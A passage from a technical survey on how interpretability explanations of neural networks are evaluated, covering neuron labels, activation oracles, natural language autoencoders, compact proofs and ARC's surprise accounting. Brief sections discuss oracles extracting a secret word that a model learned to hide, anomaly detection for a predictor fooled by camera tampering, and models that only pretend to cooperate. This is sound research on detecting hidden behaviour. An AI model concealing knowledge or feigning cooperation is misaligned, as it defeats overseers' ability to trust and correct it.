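Some explanations failed because they didn't apply to the input whose output participants had to predict. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and one method attributed this to the word "bittersweet". Participants then had to predict the output for a version that began "A teary film". The explanation covered only sentences containing "bittersweet", so it didn't help them make the prediction.

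*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) deals with such cases by checking whether an explanation logically entails an answer for the changed input. Its precision score is the share of correct predictions among the inputs where the explanation entails an answer. An explanation that entails an answer for only one easy input could score high on precision, so the paper also measures generality. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) keeps Hase and Bansal's comparison, in which a predictor answers first without the explanation and then with it.

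### Labels written and scored by machines

Tests with people are far too slow for a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated both the writing of labels and the prediction test. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure:

1. Run GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 50,000 pieces of text, and select the 20 that activate a neuron most.
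2. Show these to GPT-4, a much larger model, which writes a short label for the neuron.
3. Have GPT-4 predict the neuron's activation on each word of some text, using only the label.
4. Score the label by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

A more direct test is to put the predicted activations into the network and see how much its outputs change:

$$\text{ablation score}=1-\frac{D_{\text{predicted}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}$$

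Here D is the average change in the next-word probabilities when the neuron's activations are replaced with either the predictions or their mean. A label scores 1 if substituting the predictions changes nothing, and 0 if it changes the probabilities as much as substituting the mean does. This test takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation.

OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the 307,200 labels scored poorly, but that over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of these high-scoring labels for two kinds of error. To find false positives, they had a language model write words and phrases that fitted the label, put them in sentences, and checked whether the neuron was active. To find false negatives, they searched a large body of text for passages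 that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered them.

On average, the neurons were active on only 64 per cent of the text that fitted their labels (precision), and the labels covered only 50 per cent of the text that activated the neurons (recall). For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56. Its correlation with the original scores was −0.1, so among these labels a higher score from GPT-4 did not indicate a better label.

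Huang and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". GPT-4's score came from ten passages, five that strongly activate the neuron and five chosen at random. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance of finding it in any of the five random passages is about 0.5 per cent. So the label will almost always get a perfect score, although half of it is false.

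They also tested groups of neurons with similar labels, using a linear probe (a weighted sum trained to predict whether the label applies). With 16 such neurons, the F1 score rose to 0.73. But 16 neurons chosen at random reached 0.69, so most of that score did not depend on choosing neurons by their labels.

An accurate label might still describe an activation that the network never uses. Huang and colleagues tested this with interchange interventions. If some neurons carry the year in "The year after 2023 is", replacing their values with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran similar tests for unit conversion, verb tenses and capital cities.

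On most tasks, swapping the neurons that the labels picked out had about the same effect as swapping random ones. Swapping neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words had a far larger effect, so the network contained neurons that mattered, but the labels mostly failed to identify them. Huang and colleagues never found a task where swapping a single neuron changed the output in the right way, so part of the problem may be that single neurons are the wrong things to label.

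Many labels are also vague. More than 30 per cent contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean pizza toppings, all Italian food, or both. Without a clear scope, it is hard to say which activations would prove the label wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language than in English.

### Too generic, too specific

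Suppose a neuron is active on 10 pictures out of 1,000, and these are the only pictures of dogs. Another 190 pictures show other animals, and five of the dogs are black. Here is how four possible labels score:

| Label | Pictures covered | Recall | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Animals | 200 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Black dogs | 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.995 |
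| Nothing | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0.99 |

Whether a broad label scores badly depends on the metric. Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 pictures for which the label correctly predicts whether the neuron is active. The neuron is inactive on 990 of them, so the label "never active" has higher accuracy than "animals". "Animals" has perfect recall, but so would "pictures". Precision is the same for "black dogs" as for "dogs".

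*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines which of 18 metrics, most of them from earlier work, detect labels that are too generic or too specific. In one popular evaluation, people look at the inputs that activate a neuron most and say whether the label fits. The paper points out that this measures only recall.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested each metric by altering the correct labels for a neuron's inputs. In the missing-labels test, they removed about half of the positive labels at random, as if the explanation were too specific. In the extra-labels test, they about doubled the number of positive labels by adding more at random, as if the explanation were too generic. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90 per cent of neurons in both tests. They used real neurons from vision and language models, as well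 as simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

| Result | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Passed both tests | F1, intersection over union, correlation, cosine similarity, area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) |
| Missed labels that were too generic | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUC, correlation on top-and-random samples |
| Missed labels that were too specific | Precision, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC, mean activation difference |
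| Missed both | Accuracy, Spearman (rank) correlation with either kind of sampling |
| Inconclusive | WPMI (a measure based on mutual information), inverse AUPRC |

Most failures involved rarely active neurons. In the dog example, ten extra labels reduce the F1 score from 1 to 0.67 but reduce accuracy by only 0.01. For a neuron active on one picture in 2,000, doubling the labels would reduce accuracy by 0.0005, too small a drop for accuracy to pass the test. This matters for sparse autoencoder features, which are rarely active.

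Correlation passed on ordinary samples but failed on top-and-random samples, in which half the inputs strongly activate the neuron. Bills and colleagues used such samples because a small random sample might contain no activations. But these samples underrepresent false positives. Across all 1,000 pictures, the correlation between "animals" and the dog neuron is 0.20. In a sample of the ten dogs and ten random other pictures, about two of which show animals, it is 0.82.

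Oikarinen and colleagues then tested how well the metrics pick out the correct label for neurons with a known function, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. Ordinary correlation scored highest, at 0.88 out of a possible 1. Recall scored 0.67, and correlation on top-and-random samples scored 0.66. The metrics that passed the first two tests generally did better here too, which is some evidence that those tests measure something useful.

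They describe the two tests as necessary but not sufficient. A good metric also needs suitable test inputs. If the only animals in the 1,000 pictures had been dogs, the labels "animals" and "dogs" would cover the same pictures, and every metric would score them equally.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, described the same difficulty in 2024 for sparse autoencoder features. Their example is a feature active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but random text rarely contains the counterexamples that would show this. They suggest looking for counterexamples in text that activates similar features. They also asked a language model to write passages to fit each label, and for a significant fraction of the labels the passages failed to activate the feature. This test is useful for detecting labels that are too broad, though Oikarinen and colleagues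 warn that using generated inputs favours labels that are too specific.

### Coverage, validity and sharpness

*EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) gives a more general account of the trade-off between whether an explanation is right and how much it rules out. It notes that people draw conclusions about a whole network from a few explanations. In one film review, "memorable" had a Shapley-based attribution of 0.48, so someone might conclude that all strongly positive words get high attributions.

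Zhou and colleagues turn such conclusions into rules. Each rule says which words it applies to and what range their attributions should fall in. They then measure three properties:

- Coverage is the share of all words that the rule applies to.
- Validity is the share of those words whose attributions fall in the predicted range.
- Sharpness is one minus the chance that the attribution of a randomly chosen word would fall in that range.

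| Rule | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words at least as positive as "memorable" score 0.48 to 1 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| The same words score −0.01 to 1 | 1.6% | 90.4% | 28.6% |
| Every word scores −1 to 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The last rule is true by definition, because the attributions are scaled to lie between −1 and 1. It has perfect coverage and validity but gives the reader no information, and only the sharpness score shows this. The middle rule is not much better. It is correct for about 90 per cent of strongly positive words, but the same range would be correct for 71 per cent of words chosen at random. When it is correct, it provides about half a bit of information per word, while the first rule would provide about nine bits.

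The first rule is almost always wrong, but strongly positive words are still about 15 times as likely as random words to have attributions that high. A researcher could report that comparison instead of either the precise rule, which is usually false, or a vaguer rule that is usually true.

The label "animals" has the same ambiguity. It could mean that the neuron is active only on animals, which is true but not very sharp, or that it is active on all animals, which is much sharper but false for 190 pictures. Recall measures how well the label does on the first reading, and precision on the second.

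### Putting whole activations into words

A neuron label describes one neuron's activation across many inputs, whereas newer methods describe all the activations at one point in a single text. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The training questions, such as those about the surrounding text, had known answers. They then tested the oracles on different tasks, such as finding a secret word that the other model had learned to hide.

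An oracle could answer many questions about the surrounding text by working out what the text was. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) therefore adds a comparison with a model that gets the original text and no activations. On some existing tasks, the activations provided no apparent benefit. The comparison is equivalent to Hase and Bansal's test without explanations, and without it a correct description is weak evidence of insight into the network. The secret-word task is harder to pass by working out the text, because the word does not appear in the model's outputs.

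Users also need to know when to trust an oracle's answers. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence on the secret-word task. When the user could list the possible words, having the oracle score each one worked best. For free-form answers, the best estimate was how often 20 sampled answers agreed. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is not good evidence that the concept is absent, because *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

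Oracles need training questions with known answers, which limits what they can learn to describe. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two language models together. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

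$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a prediction test in which the reader is a model trained alongside the model that writes the descriptions. The two can score well even if the reader interprets the words differently than a person would. The researchers acknowledge this, and start both models on ordinary summaries of text to keep the descriptions readable. They report that the descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved.

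*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests what happens when training starts from false descriptions instead. The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model called Qwen2.5-7B:

| Starting descriptions | Final FVE | Plausible claims at the start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

"Plausible" here means that another language model judged a claim to be true of the text. The two pairs reconstruct activations almost equally well, although 99.3 per cent of one pair's claims are implausible. So a high reconstruction score does not show that a description is true. One reason may be that the false descriptions usually quoted the last word correctly. A pair that started from descriptions of only the end of the text reached 0.67.

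The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual training documents, so a larger system might give better results. Anthropic's version for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE of 0.61, but 64 per cent of its claims about themes and 24 per cent of its claims about details were plausible. This comparison also suggests that reconstruction scores are a poor guide to whether the claims are true.

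Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran two tests in addition to the reconstruction score. In the first, when Claude was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the description to be about a mouse, turned the change into an adjustment to Claude's activations, and got the intended kind of rhyme roughly half the time. In the second, they had AI agents investigate a model trained to misbehave, and agents given the descriptions found the cause more often than agents using the baseline methods. The second test comes much closer to Hase and Bansal's comparison, because the agents had not been trained together with the writer and had to use the descriptions as ordinary English.

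## Compression: compact proofs and surprise accounting

A simulation test measures an explanation and its reader together, so a low score may be the reader's fault. On the compression view, an explanation is adequate to the extent that it shortens a proof about the network or makes the network's behaviour less surprising. Both can be measured without anyone having to read or judge the explanation.

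### Proving that a network works

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried out proof length on max-of-K, a task in which a network receives K whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. They mostly used K = 4, which gives 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLPs, from different random starting weights. The models' average accuracy over all inputs was 99.92 per cent.

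All the networks work in much the same way. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, then copies what it attends to into the output, so the network usually outputs the largest number. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head.

A proof in this setting establishes a lower bound on a particular network's accuracy. It consists of an argument that holds for any weights and a calculation on that network's weights. The calculation makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so Gross and colleagues measure length by counting arithmetic operations.

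The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. It gives the exact accuracy but is extremely long. At the other extreme, a proof that the accuracy is at least 0 per cent needs no calculation. Proofs that use the mechanism fall in between. One checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To cover (50, 20, 7, 30), for example, it checks inputs such as (50, 20, 20, 30) and (50, 7, 7, 30). Gross and colleagues show that if a network of this design gets all the relevant simpler inputs right, it must also get the original input right. They call this the cubic proof because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

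Shorter proofs consider only two numbers at a time and assume the worst about everything else. Here are some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with the direct path simplified and its error bounded crudely | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

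The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The guarantees weaken quickly as proofs get shorter still. A guarantee of 0.0003 per cent is worthless, because a network that always answered 63 would be right 6 per cent of the time.

The averaging trick tightens bounds that are loose because a proof treats related terms separately. Suppose a proof needs the smallest possible value of y + (1 − y), where y is 0 or 1. The sum is always 1, but if the proof bounds each term separately, each can be as low as 0, so the proof guarantees only that the sum is at least 0. The trick moves the part of one term that depends on y into the other before looking for the worst case. For max-of-K, this doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

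Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. They also checked the approach on 604 further networks with various values of K. To test whether shorter proofs use more understanding, they counted the free numbers each proof leaves unexplained. Brute force leaves 2³⁰, one for each possible answer to each input. The cubic proof leaves 2¹⁴, and the sub-cubic ones leave 2¹² or 2¹³.

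They also compared proofs of the same length. Some sub-cubic proofs assume that attention follows a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. The more closely a network fit this pattern, the tighter the guarantee tended to be, although even in the clearest case the fit accounted for only 41 per cent of the variation in tightness.

Gross and colleagues describe a proof as an ablation that gives the unexplained parts of the network the worst possible values, rather than average or random ones. Errors therefore can't cancel out and let a false hypothesis pass, as they can in causal scrubbing. If the explanation is false, the guarantee may be loose, but it still holds. The brute-force proof gives a perfect guarantee with no understanding of the network, so a guarantee's tightness means little unless the proof's length is also reported, just as a circuit's faithfulness means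 little without its size.

### Small errors that add up

Worst-case bounds are loose when there are many small errors. If 10,000 independent errors each push a result up or down by 1, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 100. A proof that uses no information about how the errors combine has to allow for a total of 10,000.

This happened even in the one-layer network. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each of which is close to a much simpler one. But when Gross and colleagues assumed that these small differences combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the guarantee became trivial. They could avoid this by multiplying out the matrices, which makes the proof longer. They suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation of why such errors don't build up in a network.

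Follow-up work has extended the method, but not to whole language models. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gave a formal proof for an MLP that does modular addition, a component that earlier researchers had left unexplained. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that a more detailed explanation of networks trained on group operations (a family of algebra problems) gives a tighter guarantee with a proof of the same length.

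In all these cases, people had to write the proof by hand for each network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines how to generate one from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but reconstructs activations at many layers from a single set of features. The error bound grows from layer to layer:

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\delta_l$$

Here ε is the bound on the difference between the network's activations and the crosscoder's reconstruction, K_l is the most that layer l can magnify a difference, and δ_l is the new error at that layer. If each layer could double a difference, an error at the first of ten layers could be 512 times as large by the last. With current crosscoders, the guarantee is vacuous for the full model but not within a single MLP layer.

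Part of the new error comes from treating each neuron as if only one feature drove it. In a small model that writes stories, the dominant feature supplied on average 30 per cent of the features' total contribution to a neuron. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on the other features raised this to 60 per cent with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. A stronger penalty raised it to 80 per cent, but reconstruction fidelity in the middle layer fell to about half its original level. Researchers can therefore make an explanation easier to prove things about, but past some point doing so makes it less accurate.

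Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved bounds on how far a sparse autoencoder can diverge from the network when words in the input are replaced with synonyms. They note that stability alone would be a useless standard, because an autoencoder whose active features never changed would pass whatever the network did. In GPT-2, the gap between autoencoder and network widened in later layers. The largest gap they could find by attacking the autoencoder also widened, so the trend wasn't just due to a weakness in the proof method.

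Training the autoencoder with the proof in mind cut the guaranteed gap by about 90 per cent at the layer Ladner and Althoff tested. But of the 20 most active features, only two or three provably stayed among the most active after rewording. Some of that instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction for 21 per cent of the mildest rewordings. Ladner and Althoff had to check each layer separately because tools of this kind cannot yet handle a full model.

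### Explanations that can turn out wrong

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the max-of-K work but considers guarantees of this kind unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that this is because a proof has to cover every possible interaction between parts of a network, including those irrelevant to the behaviour. Proving that there is no hidden structure is very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, although nobody knows of any reason why they shouldn't be.

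ARC's alternative is the heuristic explanation, a best guess made by assuming there is no structure except what someone has pointed out. For example, the best guess for how often a given digit appears in π is one tenth of the time. Unlike the conclusion of a proof, such a guess can change when someone points out more structure.

ARC argue that circuit researchers already reason like this. When researchers find weights connecting one curve-detecting neuron to another, they assume that no other neuron cancels the effect unless they have evidence that one does. This assumption is reasonable but can be wrong. In the IOI circuit, for example, two attention heads reduce the model's preference for the correct name.

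For max-of-K, ARC produced a heuristic explanation that roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of bounding them. Its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees did. But because they are estimates, a mistaken explanation can overstate a network's accuracy, which a proof cannot do.

### Surprise accounting

Without a guarantee, ARC needed another way to score explanations. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. ARC add two amounts:

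$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise left once it is given}$$

The surprise of an explanation is roughly the number of free choices in it that had to come out right. It corresponds to the length of a proof, and the surprise that remains in the behaviour given the explanation corresponds to the looseness of the proof's guarantee. The two kinds of surprise can be added because they have the same unit, whereas for the max-of-K proofs there is no rule for how many extra operations a percentage point of guaranteed accuracy is worth.

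ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It has a top half and a bottom half, which both use the same inputs, and a final OR gate that combines their outputs. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Cost (bits) | Surprise left (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
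| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, we treat each output as a coin toss. An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three times in four, so noticing that the final gate is an OR leaves 256 × log₂(4/3) bits of surprise. Next, ARC compare the NOT gates at the 15 pairs of matching positions in the circuit's two halves. In the layer nearest the inputs, exactly one position in each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both positions have one or neither does. This makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE to about 78 per cent. Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. The bottom half is therefore the exact negation of the top, so one of the two is always TRUE and the final OR gate always outputs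 TRUE.

Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits and reduces the remaining surprise by barely more than that, so the pattern looks almost pointless by itself. It helps much only in combination with the last pattern. Someone who built the explanation step by step and kept only the steps that clearly lowered the total could easily have stopped at 107 bits and missed the answer.

A second example shows how the accounting treats bad explanations. Suppose a network outputs True on all 1,024 possible inputs, and take the costs of the explanations as given:

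| Explanation | Cost (bits) | Surprise left (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| It outputs True three times in four | 5 | 425 | 430 |
| It outputs True one time in four | 5 | 2,048 | 2,053 |
| A list of all 1,024 outputs | 1,024 | 0 | 1,024 |
| A mechanism that implies True everywhere | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The vague explanation takes few bits to state, but the 425 bits it leaves unexplained count against it. The badly wrong one scores worse than no explanation, and the list scores no better than no explanation, even though it predicts every output. Few of the tests in earlier sections penalise both vagueness and excess detail. Causal scrubbing, for example, gives a perfect score to the hypothesis that everything matters.

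If a network has memorised unrelated facts, there may be no explanation shorter than a lookup table, and in that case ARC accepts the table as good enough.

### An explanation that covers the burglar too

ARC wants such explanations for mechanistic anomaly detection, which means checking whether a network produced a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason. Its standard example is a network that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault with a diamond in it. In training, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. Later, the network predicts that the diamond will appear, but only because a thief will tamper with the cameras. Researchers with an explanation of the normal cases can check whether it also applies to the new one, and raise an alarm if it doesn't.

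The explanation has to be narrow for this to work. "The cameras will send a picture of a diamond" is true both in the normal cases and after the tampering, so the tampering would raise no alarm. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* therefore calls for explanations specific enough to distinguish a real object from a faked picture of one.

The best explanation may not be narrow. Even if nobody tampered with the cameras in the training data, a good predictor accounts for the possibility. The best explanation of its predictions may then include tampering as one reason among many, and so also cover the burglar's tampering.

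Paul Christiano's reply, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, is to use parts of the explanation as well as the whole. Suppose the diamond appears safe because nobody tries to steal it (90 per cent of the probability), because a guard stops the thief (9.9 per cent), or because someone has tampered with the cameras (0.1 per cent). The researchers don't know which reasons are bad, but they believe the bad ones make up less than 1 per cent. So they consider every sub-explanation that still accounts for at least 99 per cent of the training behaviour, and raise an alarm if any of these fails to cover the new case. A tampering case sets off the alarm because the explanation without tampering still covers 99.9 per cent. A case where the guard stops a thief does not, because the explanation without the guard covers only 90.1 per cent and so isn't considered.

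The method will also raise false alarms. If guards had stopped thieves in only 0.5 per cent of the training cases, the researchers could leave that reason out too, and a well-guarded diamond would look suspicious. Christiano accepts that the method might flag a new and clever defence just as it flags tampering. He also requires that sub-explanations keep or drop whole mechanisms, because the method would fail if they could pick out individual cases.

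All of this is still preliminary. In 2026 an ARC researcher wrote that nobody had turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC had mostly set it aside while working on understanding why networks perform well.

### Beating random samples

In 2025, ARC adopted the more concrete goal of matching or beating random sampling, the usual way to estimate a network's average output. Sampling runs the network on many random inputs and averages the results. *Competing with sampling* sets out ARC's matching sampling principle, the belief that, given a suitable explanation, an algorithm can do at least as well in the same time by reasoning from the network's structure. The algorithm must not assume that untried inputs resemble those it has tried. If its structural estimate of the average is 0 and it then gets a 1 on each of 100 inputs, it may count those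 100 outputs but must leave its estimate for all other inputs unchanged.

ARC's first version of the principle was too permissive. An explanation could pass the test by stating the network's average output for the algorithm to repeat, without containing anything about how the network works. ARC therefore split the input into two parts and asked for the average output with the first part fixed at a random value. A short explanation can't list the answer for every possible value, so it has to contain something more general. Letting a claimant choose the decoder after seeing the results creates the same problem, which ARC's change addresses because nobody knows the question when writing the explanation.

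*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives the clearest result so far, for MLPs with random weights. The algorithm starts with statistics of the inputs, such as means and correlations, and works out approximate statistics for each layer in turn, without running the network. For a single unit max(0, x), where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, simple calculus gives an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

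For networks of fixed depth and large width n, the algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor of n for the same accuracy. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, where the algorithm sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations that sampling did. The advantage was greater for rare events. Sampling N inputs is nearly useless for estimating the probability of an event much rarer than one in N. With about as many operations as that sampling takes, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30 per cent.

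In practice the algorithm often took longer than sampling, because ARC had not optimised it for the hardware. More importantly, a random network hasn't learned anything, so it has no mechanism to explain. The result shows how to calculate what to expect when there is no structure, which is the starting point for any measure of surprise. For trained networks, ARC would need to specify which structure the algorithm should track, and they don't yet know how to do that in general.

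### What the accounts leave out

Both measures are objective once the counting rules are fixed, but those rules are partly a choice. ARC count 1 bit for noticing that the final gate is OR, because they treat AND as the only alternative. There are 16 possible gates with two inputs, and if ARC treated them all as alternatives, the same observation would count as 4 bits. ARC also count 7 bits for the seven pairs of opposite gates, although "every pair is opposite" is a single short rule, because each pair could have failed to match. These choices hardly matter when one explanation totals 23 bits and another 107, but they could easily change the ranking of two explanations with similar totals.

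A low total also doesn't mean the explanation covers what people care about. If a network outputs True on all but one of about a million inputs (2²⁰), an explanation that puts the chance of an exception at one in 2²⁰ leaves about 21 bits of surprise. An account of why that one input is different is therefore worth including only if it takes fewer than 21 bits, and this threshold stays the same even if the network does something disastrous on that input. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes a similar difficulty with models that only pretend to cooperate. An explanation of limited size has to cover the pretence, which doesn't affect the model's performance, without wasting space on other things that don't affect it either. Someone who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that they now had much clearer answers to most such questions.

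Neither measure counts the effort of finding the explanation, which may determine whether the approach scales. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano separates the bet that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation from the bet that finding one isn't much harder than training the network. He thinks the first is very likely but puts the second at less than 50-50, and he gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes a setting for studying a formal version of the first bet. It shows that wide random networks have nearly independent outputs exactly when their activation function is non-linear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs, so a striking pattern in those outputs would need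 an explanation.

Even a complete success might not help people understand the network. ARC intend their explanations for an algorithm, and expect some to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. Someone deciding whether to deploy a model could use such an explanation to better estimate how often the model fails, which is valuable, but the explanation would not teach them how the model works and could score zero on Hase and Bansal's test.

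Compact proofs are closer to something a person can use, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) argues that they have many of the virtues expected of a good explanation. One proof revealed a small fact about the max-of-K networks. Replacing the direct path's contribution with its average hardly changed the guarantee, so that contribution cannot depend much on the last number. But Gross and colleagues say their proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights. They had first worked out the mechanism by ordinary methods, then used it to make the proofs short.

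## Explanatory virtues and practical use

Compact proofs and surprise accounting are ways to judge an explanation by its accuracy and size. Philosophers of science usually list more criteria for comparing theories, and *Evaluating Explanations* adapts several of these lists to neural networks. In it, Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a property a virtue if explanations that have it are more likely to be true. Other researchers instead ask whether an explanation helps with a practical task more than simpler tools do.

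### The right kind of explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi start with a minimum standard. To count as mechanistic, an explanation has to meet four conditions:

- It is about the network itself, not a larger system that contains it, such as a chatbot with a search tool.
- The things it refers to really exist in the network.
- It follows causes step by step from input to output, without gaps.
- It makes predictions that could turn out to be false.

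Referring to real things and giving a chain of causes are separate requirements for an explanation. "The pen fell because the aether pushed a bottle into it" gives a chain of causes, but there is no aether. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but doesn't give the steps by which they make the cube heavy.

The second condition is the hardest to check, because nobody has a direct test of whether a proposed feature is real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely on a version of the no-miracles argument, which philosophers use to defend belief in electrons. If electrons didn't exist, it would be a miracle for theories about them to predict so well. By the same reasoning, an explanation that correctly predicts a network's activations at every layer and holds up under interventions is probably close to the truth.

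An explanation's success is surprising only if it was hard to achieve. Sutter and colleagues' alignment maps were flexible enough to fit even random networks, so their success was unsurprising. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the statistical tests researchers now run may be much too weak to support the argument that a successful explanation is probably true.

### Scoring what a claim rules out

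The framework combines four perspectives:

| Perspective | What a good explanation does |
|---|---|
| Bayesian | Fits the data, makes definite predictions, and is plausible given what we already know |
| Kuhnian, after the historian of science Thomas Kuhn | Is accurate, consistent, simple and wide in scope, and predicts things its author had not yet seen |
| Deutschian, after the physicist David Deutsch | Could turn out to be false, and is hard to vary |
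| Nomological | Appeals to general laws |

The Bayesian virtues have exact definitions. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation E gives to the observed data x. Precision is the average log-probability of the data if E is true:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(E)=P(x\mid E),\qquad \mathrm{Prec}(E)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log P(x\mid E)\bigr]$$

Ayonrinde and Jaburi split precision into two parts. Power is the score E would get if each observation counted separately, and unification is what E adds by connecting the observations. The two-bit black box shows how these work. Suppose it computes XOR, and the data are its four outputs:

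| Claim about the box | Accuracy | Precision (bits) | Power (bits) | Unification (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It computes some function of the inputs | 1/16 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| It depends on the first bit | 1/12 | −3.6 | −4 | 0.4 |
| It depends on the first bit alone | 0 | −1 | −4 | 3 |
| It computes OR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It computes XOR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Precision here is the negative of the uncertainty a claim leaves about the network's outputs, so vague claims score low. "It computes OR" gets a perfect 0, whether or not it is true, because it specifies every output. "It depends on the first bit alone" doesn't predict any single output, but once we see one output, we can infer the other three.

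The last row shows a problem with the definition of unification. Any claim that determines every output scores zero, whether it is a short rule or a list of outputs. Most people would say that "XOR" unifies the four outputs and a list does not, but distinguishing them requires a measure of simplicity.

Simplicity can be measured in at least three ways: by the number of things an explanation posits, the number of bits needed to state it, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently. Suppose one sparse autoencoder describes an activation with 10 features from a dictionary of 1,000, and another uses 9 from a dictionary of a million. The second uses fewer features, but specifying which ones takes about 161 bits, compared with 78 for the first. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say it is still an open question which measure is right for interpretability.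 This is a difficulty because they also consider simplicity one of the three most important virtues.

### Hard to vary

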